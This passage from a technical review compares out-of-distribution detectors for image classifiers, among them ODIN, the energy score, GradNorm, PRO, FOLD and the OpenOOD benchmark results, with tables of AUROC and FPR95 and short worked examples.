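In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) pooled the five sets of photographs and used a temperature of 1,000 for all of them, but still tuned the step size on held-out images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ODIN with this one setting for all five sets lowered the average FPR95 from 40.9% to 7.8% for their DenseNets and from 36.1% to 25.0% for their Wide ResNets. With house numbers as the familiar data, FPR95 fell much less, from 12.2% to 8.6% for the DenseNets and from 15.7%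 to 13.4% for the Wide ResNets, and AUROC worsened by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested detectors on unfamiliar images from a different set than the one used to tune them. Their scheme, OD-test, uses three image sets. They trained a classifier on the first set, the familiar images, and tuned the detector's settings and threshold to separate familiar images from the second set. They then tested how well the detector separated new familiar images from the third set, which they had not used for training or tuning. They repeated this for all 308 compatible combinations of three sets and compared the results with ordinary tests on 46 pairs of sets.

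The image sets ranged from digits, with 784 pixel values each, to STL-10's 96-by-96-pixel photographs, with 27,648 values each. Shafaei and colleagues measured accuracy on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so guessing scores 50%. They used two standard classifier designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and searched the range of settings recommended in the ODIN paper.

A network trained directly to tell the first two sets apart was almost perfectly accurate on those sets, but its accuracy averaged only 68% on the third. In general, an ordinary two-set test overstated a method's accuracy more when the method had more freedom to adapt to the second set.

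ODIN was the best method overall and consistently the best on the larger images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%. The methods' average accuracies ranged from 60% to 78%. The softmax threshold did worse on average than a method that ignores the classifier and measures the distance from an image's pixels to those of the nearest training image.

Every method was much less accurate on large images than on small ones. The number of classes also affected accuracy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number and size of images, but moving from ten classes to a hundred made detection about as hard as on the larger images. This may be because ODIN and the softmax threshold both depend on how far the top class stands out. Both methods were on average more accurate at detection with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 usually classifies images better. The choice of network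 affected ODIN less than the softmax threshold.

Shafaei and colleagues conclude from these results that none of the methods is ready for use on large images, while *Generalized ODIN* cites the same study as confirmation that ODIN is effective. Both readings are fair, because a method can rank well against others and still be too inaccurate to use.

The accuracies are not directly comparable with FPR95, because accuracy in OD-test also falls when the threshold is badly placed. Suppose a detector scores familiar images between 0.7 and 1, noise at 0.2 and unfamiliar photographs at 0.6. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.7 separates the familiar images from noise, so the threshold might be set at 0.4. The detector would then accept every photograph as familiar, and its accuracy would be 50% even though its AUROC on the photographs is 100%. An operator who set the threshold from familiar images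 alone would avoid this error.

Techapanurak and colleagues removed the problem by repeating the scheme with AUROC. For each test set, they tuned ODIN on each of the other sets in turn and averaged the results over five networks. The rows of the results must be test sets, although the caption describes them as tuning sets, because the baseline needs no tuning and has the same figures there as in their tests on single sets. The columns show AUROC in percent.

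| Network and familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Baseline | ODIN tuned on the test set | ODIN tuned on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Resized TinyImageNet | 92.7 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 90.3 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Food | 89.9 | 92.1 | 87.4 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Resized TinyImageNet | 89.2 | 90.6 | 89.4 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 |
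| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Food | 89.7 | 89.2 | 80.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Resized TinyImageNet | 77.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.4 | 91.6 | 80.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Food | 84.4 | 90.8 | 83.9 |

Tuning ODIN on other datasets lowered its score by only one or two points on resized TinyImageNet, one of its original test sets. On images of house numbers and food, which the original experiments did not include, the drop was three to eleven points, and five of the six results on these images were below the softmax baseline. The claim that the tuning set hardly matters therefore holds among the original sets but not beyond them.

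In two rows, ODIN's AUROC is below the baseline's even when ODIN is tuned on the test set. This can happen because tuning minimises FPR95, not AUROC. For the Wide ResNet and house numbers, the accuracy figures imply that FPR95 fell from about 34% to 20% while AUROC dropped by a point.

### Doing without unfamiliar images

To tune a detector without unfamiliar images, DeVries and Taylor proposed using familiar images that the classifier gets wrong instead. They chose the threshold that best separated correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from misclassified ones and applied it to the pooled photographs. For the softmax baseline, the average of the two error rates was barely higher than with a threshold chosen on real unfamiliar images. It rose from 11.6% to 11.8% on DenseNet and from 12.4% to 12.5% on the Wide ResNet.

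This sets ODIN's threshold but not T or ε, which are harder to set. In every test, the threshold was stricter than the best one, so it rejected more familiar images than necessary.

The same paper trains a network to estimate its own confidence, a number c between 0 and 1. During training, the network can buy hints. The probabilities p that enter the loss are replaced by a mixture with the correct answer y:

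p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

Because y is 1 for the true class, a network that gives that class a probability of 0.4 and reports c = 0.5 has the probability raised to 0.7, and its loss falls from 0.92 to 0.36. A penalty proportional to −log c is then added, so using a hint lowers the total loss only when a mistake is likely. At test time, c is the familiarity score. With a pixel step added, it had a lower FPR95 than ODIN in five of six comparisons on the pooled photographs. The exception was DenseNet with CIFAR-10, where ODIN had 7.8% against 16.2%. Tuning the pixel step still required unfamiliar images.

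Techapanurak and colleagues went further and removed both of ODIN's settings. From each logit, their network keeps only the cosine of the angle θ between the features and the class's weights. It multiplies this by a positive scale s, which it computes separately for each image:

logit of class i = s · cos θ_i

The scale s works like an inverse temperature, except that the network learns it during ordinary cross-entropy training. The detector applies a threshold to the largest cosine and does not use s. It needs only one forward pass, which took 0.08 seconds for 128 images on DenseNet, compared with 0.19 seconds for ODIN.

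On DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, the method had an AUROC of 97.8% on resized TinyImageNet and 96.9% on house numbers. ODIN scored 88.1% and 91.6%, even when tuned on those sets. On food images, both methods scored 90.8%. The method requires retraining the network, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.0% to 75.7% for DenseNet and from 81.0% to 78.5% for the Wide ResNet.

Having the network learn the scale was important because a fixed scale would have been one more setting to tune. With a fixed scale on Wide ResNets, AUROC against resized TinyImageNet was 96.5% for CIFAR-10 at s = 32 but only 62.0% at s = 128, while the larger scale was better for CIFAR-100. Even without cosines, adding a learned scale to ordinary logits raised the baseline from 89.2% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.6% to 88.7% on CIFAR-100. The researchers could not fully explain why the method works so well.

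### Generalized ODIN

*Generalized ODIN* arrives at a similar network from an argument about probability. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each class on the assumption that the image is familiar. By the rule for conditional probability,

p(class | familiar, x) = p(class and familiar | x) / p(familiar | x)

An unfamiliar image should have a low numerator and a low denominator, but the division removes this information, which is needed for detection. If the values are 0.09 and 0.1, the quotient is 0.9, and the classifier looks confident although the image is probably unfamiliar.

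The method therefore builds each logit as a quotient as well:

logit of class i = h_i(x) / g(x)

Here g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the features. The paper tests three choices for h_i: the usual weighted sum of the features, a negative squared distance to a point representing the class, and the cosine. Training uses only familiar images and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The detector leaves out g(x) and compares the largest h_i with a threshold. With the cosine, the network is almost the same as the one with scaled cosines, with 1/g(x) in place of s.

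Training does not force h and g to behave like the two probabilities, and the results suggest that g often does not. For ResNet-34, a network with 34 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, g alone had an AUROC between 86% and 96% against resized TinyImageNet, depending on the choice of h. With CIFAR-100 the range was 47% to 51%, no better than guessing. The cosine version of h was the most reliable. The usual weighted sum had an AUROC of only 7% in one test, with DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100 and Gaussian noise as the unfamiliar input, so the detector almost always scored noise as more familiar than real images.

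The second part of the method chooses the step size, ε. It tests six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 on familiar validation images and keeps the one that gives them the highest total score after the step. The step is assumed to raise familiar images' scores more than unfamiliar ones', so the value that raises familiar scores most should also separate the two groups well. The rule needs neither class labels nor unfamiliar images, but it does not detect when unfamiliar images' scores rise just as much.

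The paper also applied this rule to ODIN, with the temperature fixed at 1,000. The table shows FPR95 on DenseNet, converted from the share of unfamiliar images that each detector caught. "Split confidence" is the cosine version of the new method. The figures for tuned ODIN come from an earlier paper that used networks of the same design.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Baseline | ODIN, tuned on unfamiliar images | ODIN, tuned on familiar images only | Split confidence |
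|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Resized TinyImageNet | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Resized TinyImageNet | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

For CIFAR-10, most of ODIN's advantage disappeared when it could not be tuned on unfamiliar images. The grid of perturbation sizes may be part of the reason. It excludes zero, and its smallest value, 0.0025, is larger than the 0.0014 that Liang and colleagues used for most sets on this network, if both papers measure pixels on the same scale. On CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, ODIN did better when tuned without unfamiliar images than with them. Tuning on the right images should not hurt, so the reversal probably reflects differences between the trained networks, which can be large. Across three CIFAR-10 DenseNets, the share of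 resized TinyImageNet pictures that ODIN detected had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN with the new rule had a lower AUROC than the baseline on all six sets of real photographs and a higher one only on noise. On house numbers, its AUROC was 63.9%, compared with 87.7% for the baseline.

Split confidence avoided most of these problems but slightly lowered accuracy, from 77.0% to 75.9% for DenseNet on CIFAR-100. It also changes how the network is trained, as the scaled cosine method does, so unlike ODIN it can't be used to get a better signal from a classifier that is already trained.

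*Generalized ODIN* also uses larger pictures from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes of object in several styles. The classifier was trained on photographs of 173 of these classes. The unfamiliar images differed from those photographs in class, style or both, so the test could separate the effects of class and style, which the CIFAR experiments could not do. The columns show AUROC in percent, and every step size was chosen using only familiar images.

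| Unfamiliar images | What is new | Baseline | ODIN | Split confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of other classes | Class | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Sketches of the known classes | Style | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| Sketches of other classes | Class and style | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| Quick drawings of other classes | Class and style | 80.5 | 96.9 | 97.4 |

Both methods beat the baseline whenever the style was new, but fell about five points behind it when only the classes were new. Yet most detection research aims to find new classes. The result agrees with the small gains on the 20 left-out CIFAR-100 classes, where familiar and unfamiliar pictures also shared a style. It is also a reason to doubt that large gains on framed or badly resized photographs would carry over to new objects photographed with the same camera.

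## Other signals from the same network, from 2020 on

The softmax score and the cross-entropy loss depend only on the differences between logits, so if familiar images tend to have higher logits overall than unfamiliar ones, neither quantity reflects it. Since 2020, researchers have built detectors that use the overall level of the logits, and others that use the slope or curvature of the loss.

### The energy score

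Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, score each image by the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits:

energy score = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

They define "energy" as minus this quantity, so a familiar image should have low energy and a high energy score. Adding a number c to every logit raises the score by c. The chicken image, with logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, has an energy score of 2.57, and adding 10 to each logit would raise it to 12.57.

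Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class shows how the new score is related to the baseline:

log(softmax score) = top logit − energy score

The predicted-label loss is minus the left side, so the energy score equals the top logit plus this loss, or 2.2 + 0.37 for the chicken image. Liu and colleagues argue that the top logit and the energy score both tend to be high on familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

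They illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image and one photo of a house number, both given to a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The softmax scores are 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. But a wider gap does not in itself improve detection, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, and the softmax score also ranks the CIFAR-10 image higher.

The energy score helps when it corrects the order of familiar and unfamiliar images, as in the four-class example from the discussion of temperature. The familiar image had logits (10, 8, 0, 0) and the unfamiliar one had (6, 2, 2, 2). The unfamiliar image wrongly gets the higher softmax score (0.95 against 0.88), but the familiar image gets the higher energy score (10.1 against 6.1).

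The table shows the results of Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8 | 8.3 | 95.7 | 98.4 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2 | 27.6 | 91.4 | 94.2 |
| iSUN | 56.0 | 33.7 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 59.5 | 40.1 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| House numbers | 48.5 | 35.6 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
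| Textures | 59.3 | 52.8 | 88.5 | 85.2 |
| Average | 51.0 | 33.0 | 90.9 | 91.9 |

The energy score lowered FPR95 on all six sets compared with the softmax score, by 18 points on average. AUROC rose by only one point on average, and it fell on house numbers and textures. On those two sets, the energy score must have accepted more unfamiliar images than the softmax score at some stricter thresholds, so an operator willing to reject more than 5% of familiar images might have done better with the softmax score.

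With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, using the energy score instead of softmax confidence lowered average FPR95 from 80.4% to 73.6% and raised AUROC from 75.5% to 79.6%. ODIN came close to the energy score on the same networks, with an FPR95 of 35.7% for CIFAR-10 and 74.6% for CIFAR-100. The energy score has no settings to tune and needs only one forward pass.

Liu and colleagues also divided the logits by a temperature T. Raising T from 1 to 1,000 made the energy score a worse detector, although a high temperature usually helps ODIN. When T is high, T · log(exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)) approaches the mean logit plus T · log K. The second term is the same for every image, so the score ranks images by their mean logit. ODIN's score at a high temperature ranks them by how far the top logit exceeds that mean.

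An even simpler score is the top logit, called the maximum-logit score. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists it with the energy score as a common choice. The two scores differ by the predicted-label loss, which lies between 0 and log K, so they can rank two images differently only if the images' top logits differ by less than log K. That limit is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Park and colleagues compile results for four collections of familiar images, in which the two scores' average AUROCs differ by at most 0.4 points.

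### What fixes the level of the logits

Liu and colleagues describe energy as "provably aligned with the density of inputs", meaning that images with higher energy scores are more common. The derivation assumes that the joint density of an image x and a label y is proportional to exp(z_y). Adding up over the labels then gives

log p(x) = energy score − log Z

where Z is the same for every image. Gholami, Akbari and colleagues (2023), in *ETran*, use the same formula to estimate which pretrained network will suit a new data set. The assumption is consistent with the classifier, because dividing the joint density by p(x) gives back the softmax probabilities.

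However, many other densities are just as consistent. Adding any function of the image, b(x), to all the logits leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but changes the implied density of each image by a factor proportional to exp(b(x)). Subtracting each image's energy score from all its logits would even make the energy score zero for every image, without changing the network's accuracy, loss or softmax scores.

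Burapacheep and Li (2024) make this objection in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, concluding that the energy score "does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood". Yixuan Li also co-authored the paper that introduced the score.

Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score of familiar images. The slopes of the loss partly support them. If a training step could adjust the logits directly, it would change the energy score in proportion to

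p_y − (p_1² + … + p_K²)

where y is the true class. This is never negative when the network ranks the true class first. For the chicken image it is 0.69 − 0.53 = 0.16, so the score rises. With the label "dog" it would be 0.10 − 0.53 = −0.43, and the score would fall. Training thus tends to raise the energy score on images that the network classifies correctly, but this says nothing about images outside the training data.

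The usual training procedure also limits how far the logits can all rise or fall together. The slopes of the loss with respect to the logits always add up to zero, as they do for the chicken image (0.21, −0.31 and 0.10), so gradient descent alone never changes the sum of the last layer's class weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. A network trained this way should have a mean logit close to zero on most images, whether familiar or not.

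If so, the top logit nearly equals the average margin, which ODIN uses at a high temperature. The energy score nearly equals the uniform-label loss, since the two differ only by the mean logit. This would explain why ODIN and the energy score performed so similarly on the same networks, and why a high temperature spoils the energy score, since it leaves only the mean logit, which hardly varies. On this account, the energy score can be useful without matching the density of images, mainly because it preserves large differences between logits that the softmax score compresses near 1.

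A more direct remedy is to change the training so that the level of the logits matters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their network with a second loss that penalises familiar images whose energy scores are too low and unfamiliar ones whose scores are too high. Average FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 tests fell from 33.0% to 3.3%, with almost no change in classification error. The method requires retraining and examples of unfamiliar images, which Liu and colleagues took from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection gathered from the web.

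Burapacheep and Li instead restrict the network so it cannot freely shift all its logits. Their method, INK, scales every image's feature vector and every class's weight vector to length 1. It also assumes that each class's features cluster around one direction, in a kind of bell curve on a sphere. Under this assumption, the energy score equals the log density of the features, apart from a fixed scale and an added constant.

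For ImageNet, INK's average FPR95 on three far-OOD sets was 15.3%, compared with 38.4% for the energy score on an ordinary network. On the near-OOD set NINCO it was 48.2%, compared with 60.6% for the energy score and 56.9% for the softmax score. The networks were trained differently, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the new score. INK's training loss still fits only class probabilities, so the score matches density only if real features follow the assumed distribution. Even then, it matches the density of features, which can be the same for familiar and unfamiliar images.

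### Gradients with respect to the weights

GradNorm, the detector of Huang and colleagues, measures how steeply the uniform-label loss changes with the last layer's weights. If h is the list of an image's features, the slope for the weight connecting feature h_m to class k is h_m · (p_k − 1/K). Adding up the absolute values gives

GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ · (|p_1 − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|)

The first factor is the total size of the features, and the second measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Both tend to be larger for familiar images.

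The same calculation with the predicted label gives ‖h‖₁ · 2(1 − S), where S is the softmax score. Familiar images tend to have larger features but a smaller 1 − S, so the two factors offset each other. For example, in a ten-class problem, a familiar image might have a feature size of 200 and a softmax score of 0.95, and an unfamiliar one 100 and 0.90. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, the predicted-label gradient is 20 for both images, while GradNorm is 340 for the familiar image and 160 for the unfamiliar one. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, the predicted-label gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images also overlapped heavily.

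On an ImageNet classifier, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7% over four unfamiliar sets, compared with 71.0% for the energy score, 73.0% for ODIN and 77.0% for the softmax score. Using the gradients of all layers instead of just the last one raised GradNorm's FPR95 to 69.4%.

A single forward pass is enough to compute GradNorm because the formula contains only the features and the probabilities. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) therefore asked whether gradients contribute anything in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* In six tests that paired handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the second factor alone had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm.

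For ImageNet they used the same network and unfamiliar sets as Huang and colleagues. There the size of the features did help:

| Score | Average AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Softmax score | 79.2 |
| Distance from uniform | 81.6 |
| Energy score | 82.7 |
| Distance from uniform × feature size (GradNorm) | 86.4 |
| Energy score × feature size | 87.9 |

The best-scoring method in the table uses no gradient. Measuring feature size another way raised its AUROC to 91.7%, but Igoe and colleagues chose that measure using the test sets and acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

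They also tested the idea that unfamiliar images have unusual gradients because the network would have to learn new features for them. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer. The score they designed around this idea had an average AUROC of 78.7% with gradients from the whole network but 92.5% with the last layer alone.

Igoe and colleagues conclude that existing methods get nothing from gradients that simpler calculations could not provide. The formula for gradients with respect to the last layer's weights makes this hard to dispute for those gradients. Gradients with respect to pixels, which ODIN uses, pass through every layer and do not reduce to two such factors. The experiments by Igoe and colleagues do not settle whether pixel gradients add anything.

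### Lowering the score instead of raising it

ODIN's pixel step raises the softmax score. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes PRO, a detector that instead shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score. PRO repeats this step several times and keeps the lowest score it finds, because a step can overshoot and raise the score again. With the softmax score, PRO in effect searches near the image for the highest predicted-label loss.

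PRO relies on the network's confidence falling more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. According to the paper, ODIN's step fails on near-OOD images because it makes the network falsely confident about them, while familiar images already score so high that their scores can hardly rise.

On a standard CIFAR-10 network, PRO lowered the softmax score's FPR95 from 53.1% to 38.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 43.3% to 32.2% on TinyImageNet, but raised it from 23.6% to 28.7% on handwritten digits. Across six datasets, average FPR95 fell from 37.2% to 31.4%, while average AUROC rose only from 89.8% to 90.1%.

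According to the paper, PRO should work better on networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. Such training lowers the worst loss within a small distance of each training image. If this worst loss averages less than 0.2 on familiar images and the predicted class is the true one, the lowest softmax score near a familiar image averages more than exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. Training does not guarantee this for unfamiliar images.

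On a network that the paper describes as adversarially trained, PRO improved generalized entropy, which uses several class probabilities, more than it improved the ordinary softmax score. With the softmax score, PRO lowered average FPR95 from 32.9% to 26.4% and left AUROC at 91.6%. With generalized entropy, it lowered FPR95 from 42.9% to 19.8% and raised AUROC from 92.1% to 95.0%.

ODIN and PRO seem to rely on opposite properties of the same networks. ODIN's step helps when familiar images have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones, and PRO's helps when they have smaller gradients. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image start with equal scores, small steps in opposite directions cannot both help to separate them.

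The observations behind PRO and ODIN can both be true, because a softmax score near 1 changes little even when the logits change a lot. In the earlier two-class example, a step that lowers the scores takes the familiar image from 0.99 to 0.96 and the unfamiliar one from 0.70 to 0.57. The unfamiliar image loses more confidence, consistent with PRO, even though the familiar image has the larger gradient in its logits, consistent with ODIN.

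In this example, PRO's step would nevertheless make detection harder. The gap between logits is 3.7 larger for the familiar image than for the unfamiliar one before the step, but only 2.9 larger after it. ODIN's step would increase this difference to 4.6. A larger average drop for unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that PRO improves the ranking. The lower FPR95 on near-OOD images is stronger evidence, at least for the networks in those tests. The original ODIN experiments used other networks, mostly other unfamiliar images and usually a temperature of 1,000, so the opposite step could work better there.

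*TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) combines the slope and curvature of the predicted class's probability with a separately trained model of image density. The density model adds information that the classifier's loss does not contain.

### The curvature of the loss

A gradient measures how steep the loss is. The Hessian, here the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's weights, measures how quickly that steepness changes. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward most sharply. Its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, measures total curvature.

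In a study from June 2026, Park and colleagues measured both of them on familiar and unfamiliar images. The table shows the largest eigenvalue, averaged over the unfamiliar sets in each group.

| Familiar images | Familiar | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

The far-OOD averages combine very different values. For the CIFAR-10 network, the figure was 6,978 for house numbers but only 1,710 for scenes. The figure for scenes was not far above the 1,398 for TinyImageNet, a near-OOD set.

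Park and colleagues describe the matrix only as "the Hessian of the loss" and do not say which label they used for images outside the known classes. The label matters less for curvature than for the loss. Cross-entropy is the energy score minus the logit of the labelled class. That logit is linear in the last layer's features, so its second derivative with respect to them is zero, and the curvature there is the same for every label. In earlier layers, the label can still affect the curvature.

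Their detector, FOLD, takes advantage of this. It uses the energy score as its loss, which requires no label, and computes the trace of its Hessian with respect to the features instead of the weights. If w_i is the list of weights for class i, the trace is

p_1 · ‖w_1 − w̄‖² + … + p_K · ‖w_K − w̄‖²

where w̄ is the average of the weight lists, with each class weighted by its probability. A high value suggests an unfamiliar image. With two classes whose weight lists are 2 units apart, the trace is 1 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.04 for a 99–1 prediction. It therefore measures how widely the network spreads its probability, and it counts a split between very different classes more heavily than one between similar classes. Like the softmax score, it does not change when all the logits shift together, and it is close to zero for an unfamiliar image that the network classifies with near certainty.

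FOLD also reduces the influence of feature size by dividing each image's feature vector by its length raised to a power α, between 0 and 1, before computing the probabilities. This acts like a separate temperature for each image. With α = 1, every feature vector has the same length. Park and colleagues found that values near 1 worked best for CIFAR and about 0.2 for ImageNet. Both the trace and the rescaling add little computation to a forward pass.

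Averaged over the two CIFAR datasets and two versions of ImageNet, FOLD had an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 84.4% for the softmax score and 85.4% for the energy score. Its FPR95 was 42.4%, compared with 48.7% for softmax and 50.0% for energy. The paper's abstract reports improvements of 1.6 points of AUROC and 2.3 points of FPR95 over the best earlier methods, but those figures are for a variant that also caps unusually large feature values.

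Much of the gain comes from the rescaling, as Park and colleagues' own tests show. They applied the same treatment to the ordinary softmax score and chose the best α for each method:

| Familiar images | Score | AUROC, original | AUROC, rescaled | FPR95, original | FPR95, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 89.8 | 92.0 | 37.2 | 27.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | FOLD | 89.7 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 29.4 |
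| ImageNet, 200 classes | Softmax | 87.4 | 88.3 | 43.2 | 40.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | FOLD | 87.8 | 88.7 | 44.1 | 40.2 |

When both scores use rescaled features, curvature improves AUROC by less than half a point and slightly worsens FPR95 on CIFAR-10. Thresholding the softmax score still amounts to thresholding the predicted-label loss, now computed from each image's rescaled features.

Park and colleagues support FOLD with a theorem for two classes with normally distributed features. They prove that unfamiliar images have a larger average trace if their average features lie no further from the decision boundary than those of familiar images. This condition, which roughly means that the network is no more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, is the one most likely to fail.

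FOLD's α is another setting that the researchers tuned on unfamiliar validation images. A variant called AutoFOLD uses familiar ones instead. It removes the true class's logit from the network's output for each image, treats the result as unfamiliar, and chooses the α that best separates the altered outputs from the originals. AutoFOLD matched FOLD on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC was 2.2 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 points lower on the full ImageNet, which reduced its average to 86.2%.

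## Common benchmarks from 2022 to 2026

Until 2022, researchers mostly chose their own test images for papers on detection. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues reviewed 63 articles published from 2015 to 2021. CIFAR-10 appeared in 87% of them and CIFAR-100 in 57%, as either familiar or unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues complained that some researchers reported results only on the datasets where their method did well, and that other tests were so easy that scores exceeded 99%. They built OpenOOD to run many detectors on the same networks and images. On version 1.5, released in 2023, ODIN does worse than the softmax baseline on every group of near-OOD images and better on most groups of far-OOD images.

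### How OpenOOD tests a detector

Version 1.5 uses four sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1K) and a subset with 200 classes (ImageNet-200).

| Familiar images | Near-OOD images | Far-OOD images | Unfamiliar images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 | 20 TinyImageNet classes |
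| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 | 20 TinyImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Part of OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. iNaturalist has images of living species, and OpenImage-O has photographs selected from a large public collection. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were near-OOD in the first version of OpenOOD but are far-OOD in version 1.5, so near-OOD results for ImageNet are not comparable between the two versions.

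Some images in the "unfamiliar" sets show familiar classes, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet pictures from the CIFAR-10 test and 1,305 pictures from Places365. For CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues had removed 2,502 pictures, a quarter of the TinyImageNet test set, in the first version of the benchmark.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a share c of the supposedly unfamiliar images is really familiar, and a detector scores them like any other familiar image. Each of these images then loses to a random familiar image half the time, so

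measured AUROC = (1 − c) · true AUROC + c · 50%

Even a perfect detector would score only 94% with c at 12%, roughly the share in the CIFAR-10 test, and 87.5% with c at 25%.

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from the same unfamiliar set they tested it on. OpenOOD version 1.5 tunes each detector on unfamiliar images whose classes do not appear in the test, and keeps the settings with the highest AUROC. This is stricter than Liang and colleagues' procedure but less strict than OD-test, which tuned and tested on different collections. For CIFAR, the tuning images and some of the test images both come from TinyImageNet, so they share a style even though their classes differ.

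Zhang and colleagues also dropped the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images that the ODIN paper had used, because they had obvious artifacts. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, three times on each of the three smaller familiar sets and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K they used a single pretrained ResNet-50, so they could not measure how much those results would vary between training runs.

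### ODIN against the softmax baseline

The table shows AUROC in percent from version 1.5, averaged over the sets in each group.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.0 | 82.9 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.7 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.3 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.8 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
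| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 83.3 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 90.1 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near-OOD | 76.0 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far-OOD | 85.2 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

ODIN scores 0.4 to 5.2 points below the baseline on near-OOD images. On far-OOD images, it scores 1.5 to 4.2 points above the baseline for three of the four familiar sets. The exception is CIFAR-10, where Liang and colleagues had reported some of their largest gains. ODIN beats the energy score only on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200. It ties with the energy score on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, but takes more computation.

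ODIN appears further behind the baseline on CIFAR-10 when measured by FPR95. Version 1.5 counts unfamiliar images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Park and colleagues copied the figures for older detectors from version 1.5 into their comparison. Averaged over all the unfamiliar sets, ODIN's FPR95 for CIFAR-10 is 63.8%, compared with 37.2% for the baseline. ODIN is better than the baseline only on ImageNet-1K, at 55.4% against 57.1%.

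Several explanations for ODIN's weaker results are plausible, though the benchmark does not test them separately. The original test images may have made ODIN look better than it was. Its largest gains on photographs came from framed or badly resized ones, which version 1.5 leaves out. The networks also differ. ODIN's strongest early results came from DenseNet, and it helped less on the Wide ResNet.

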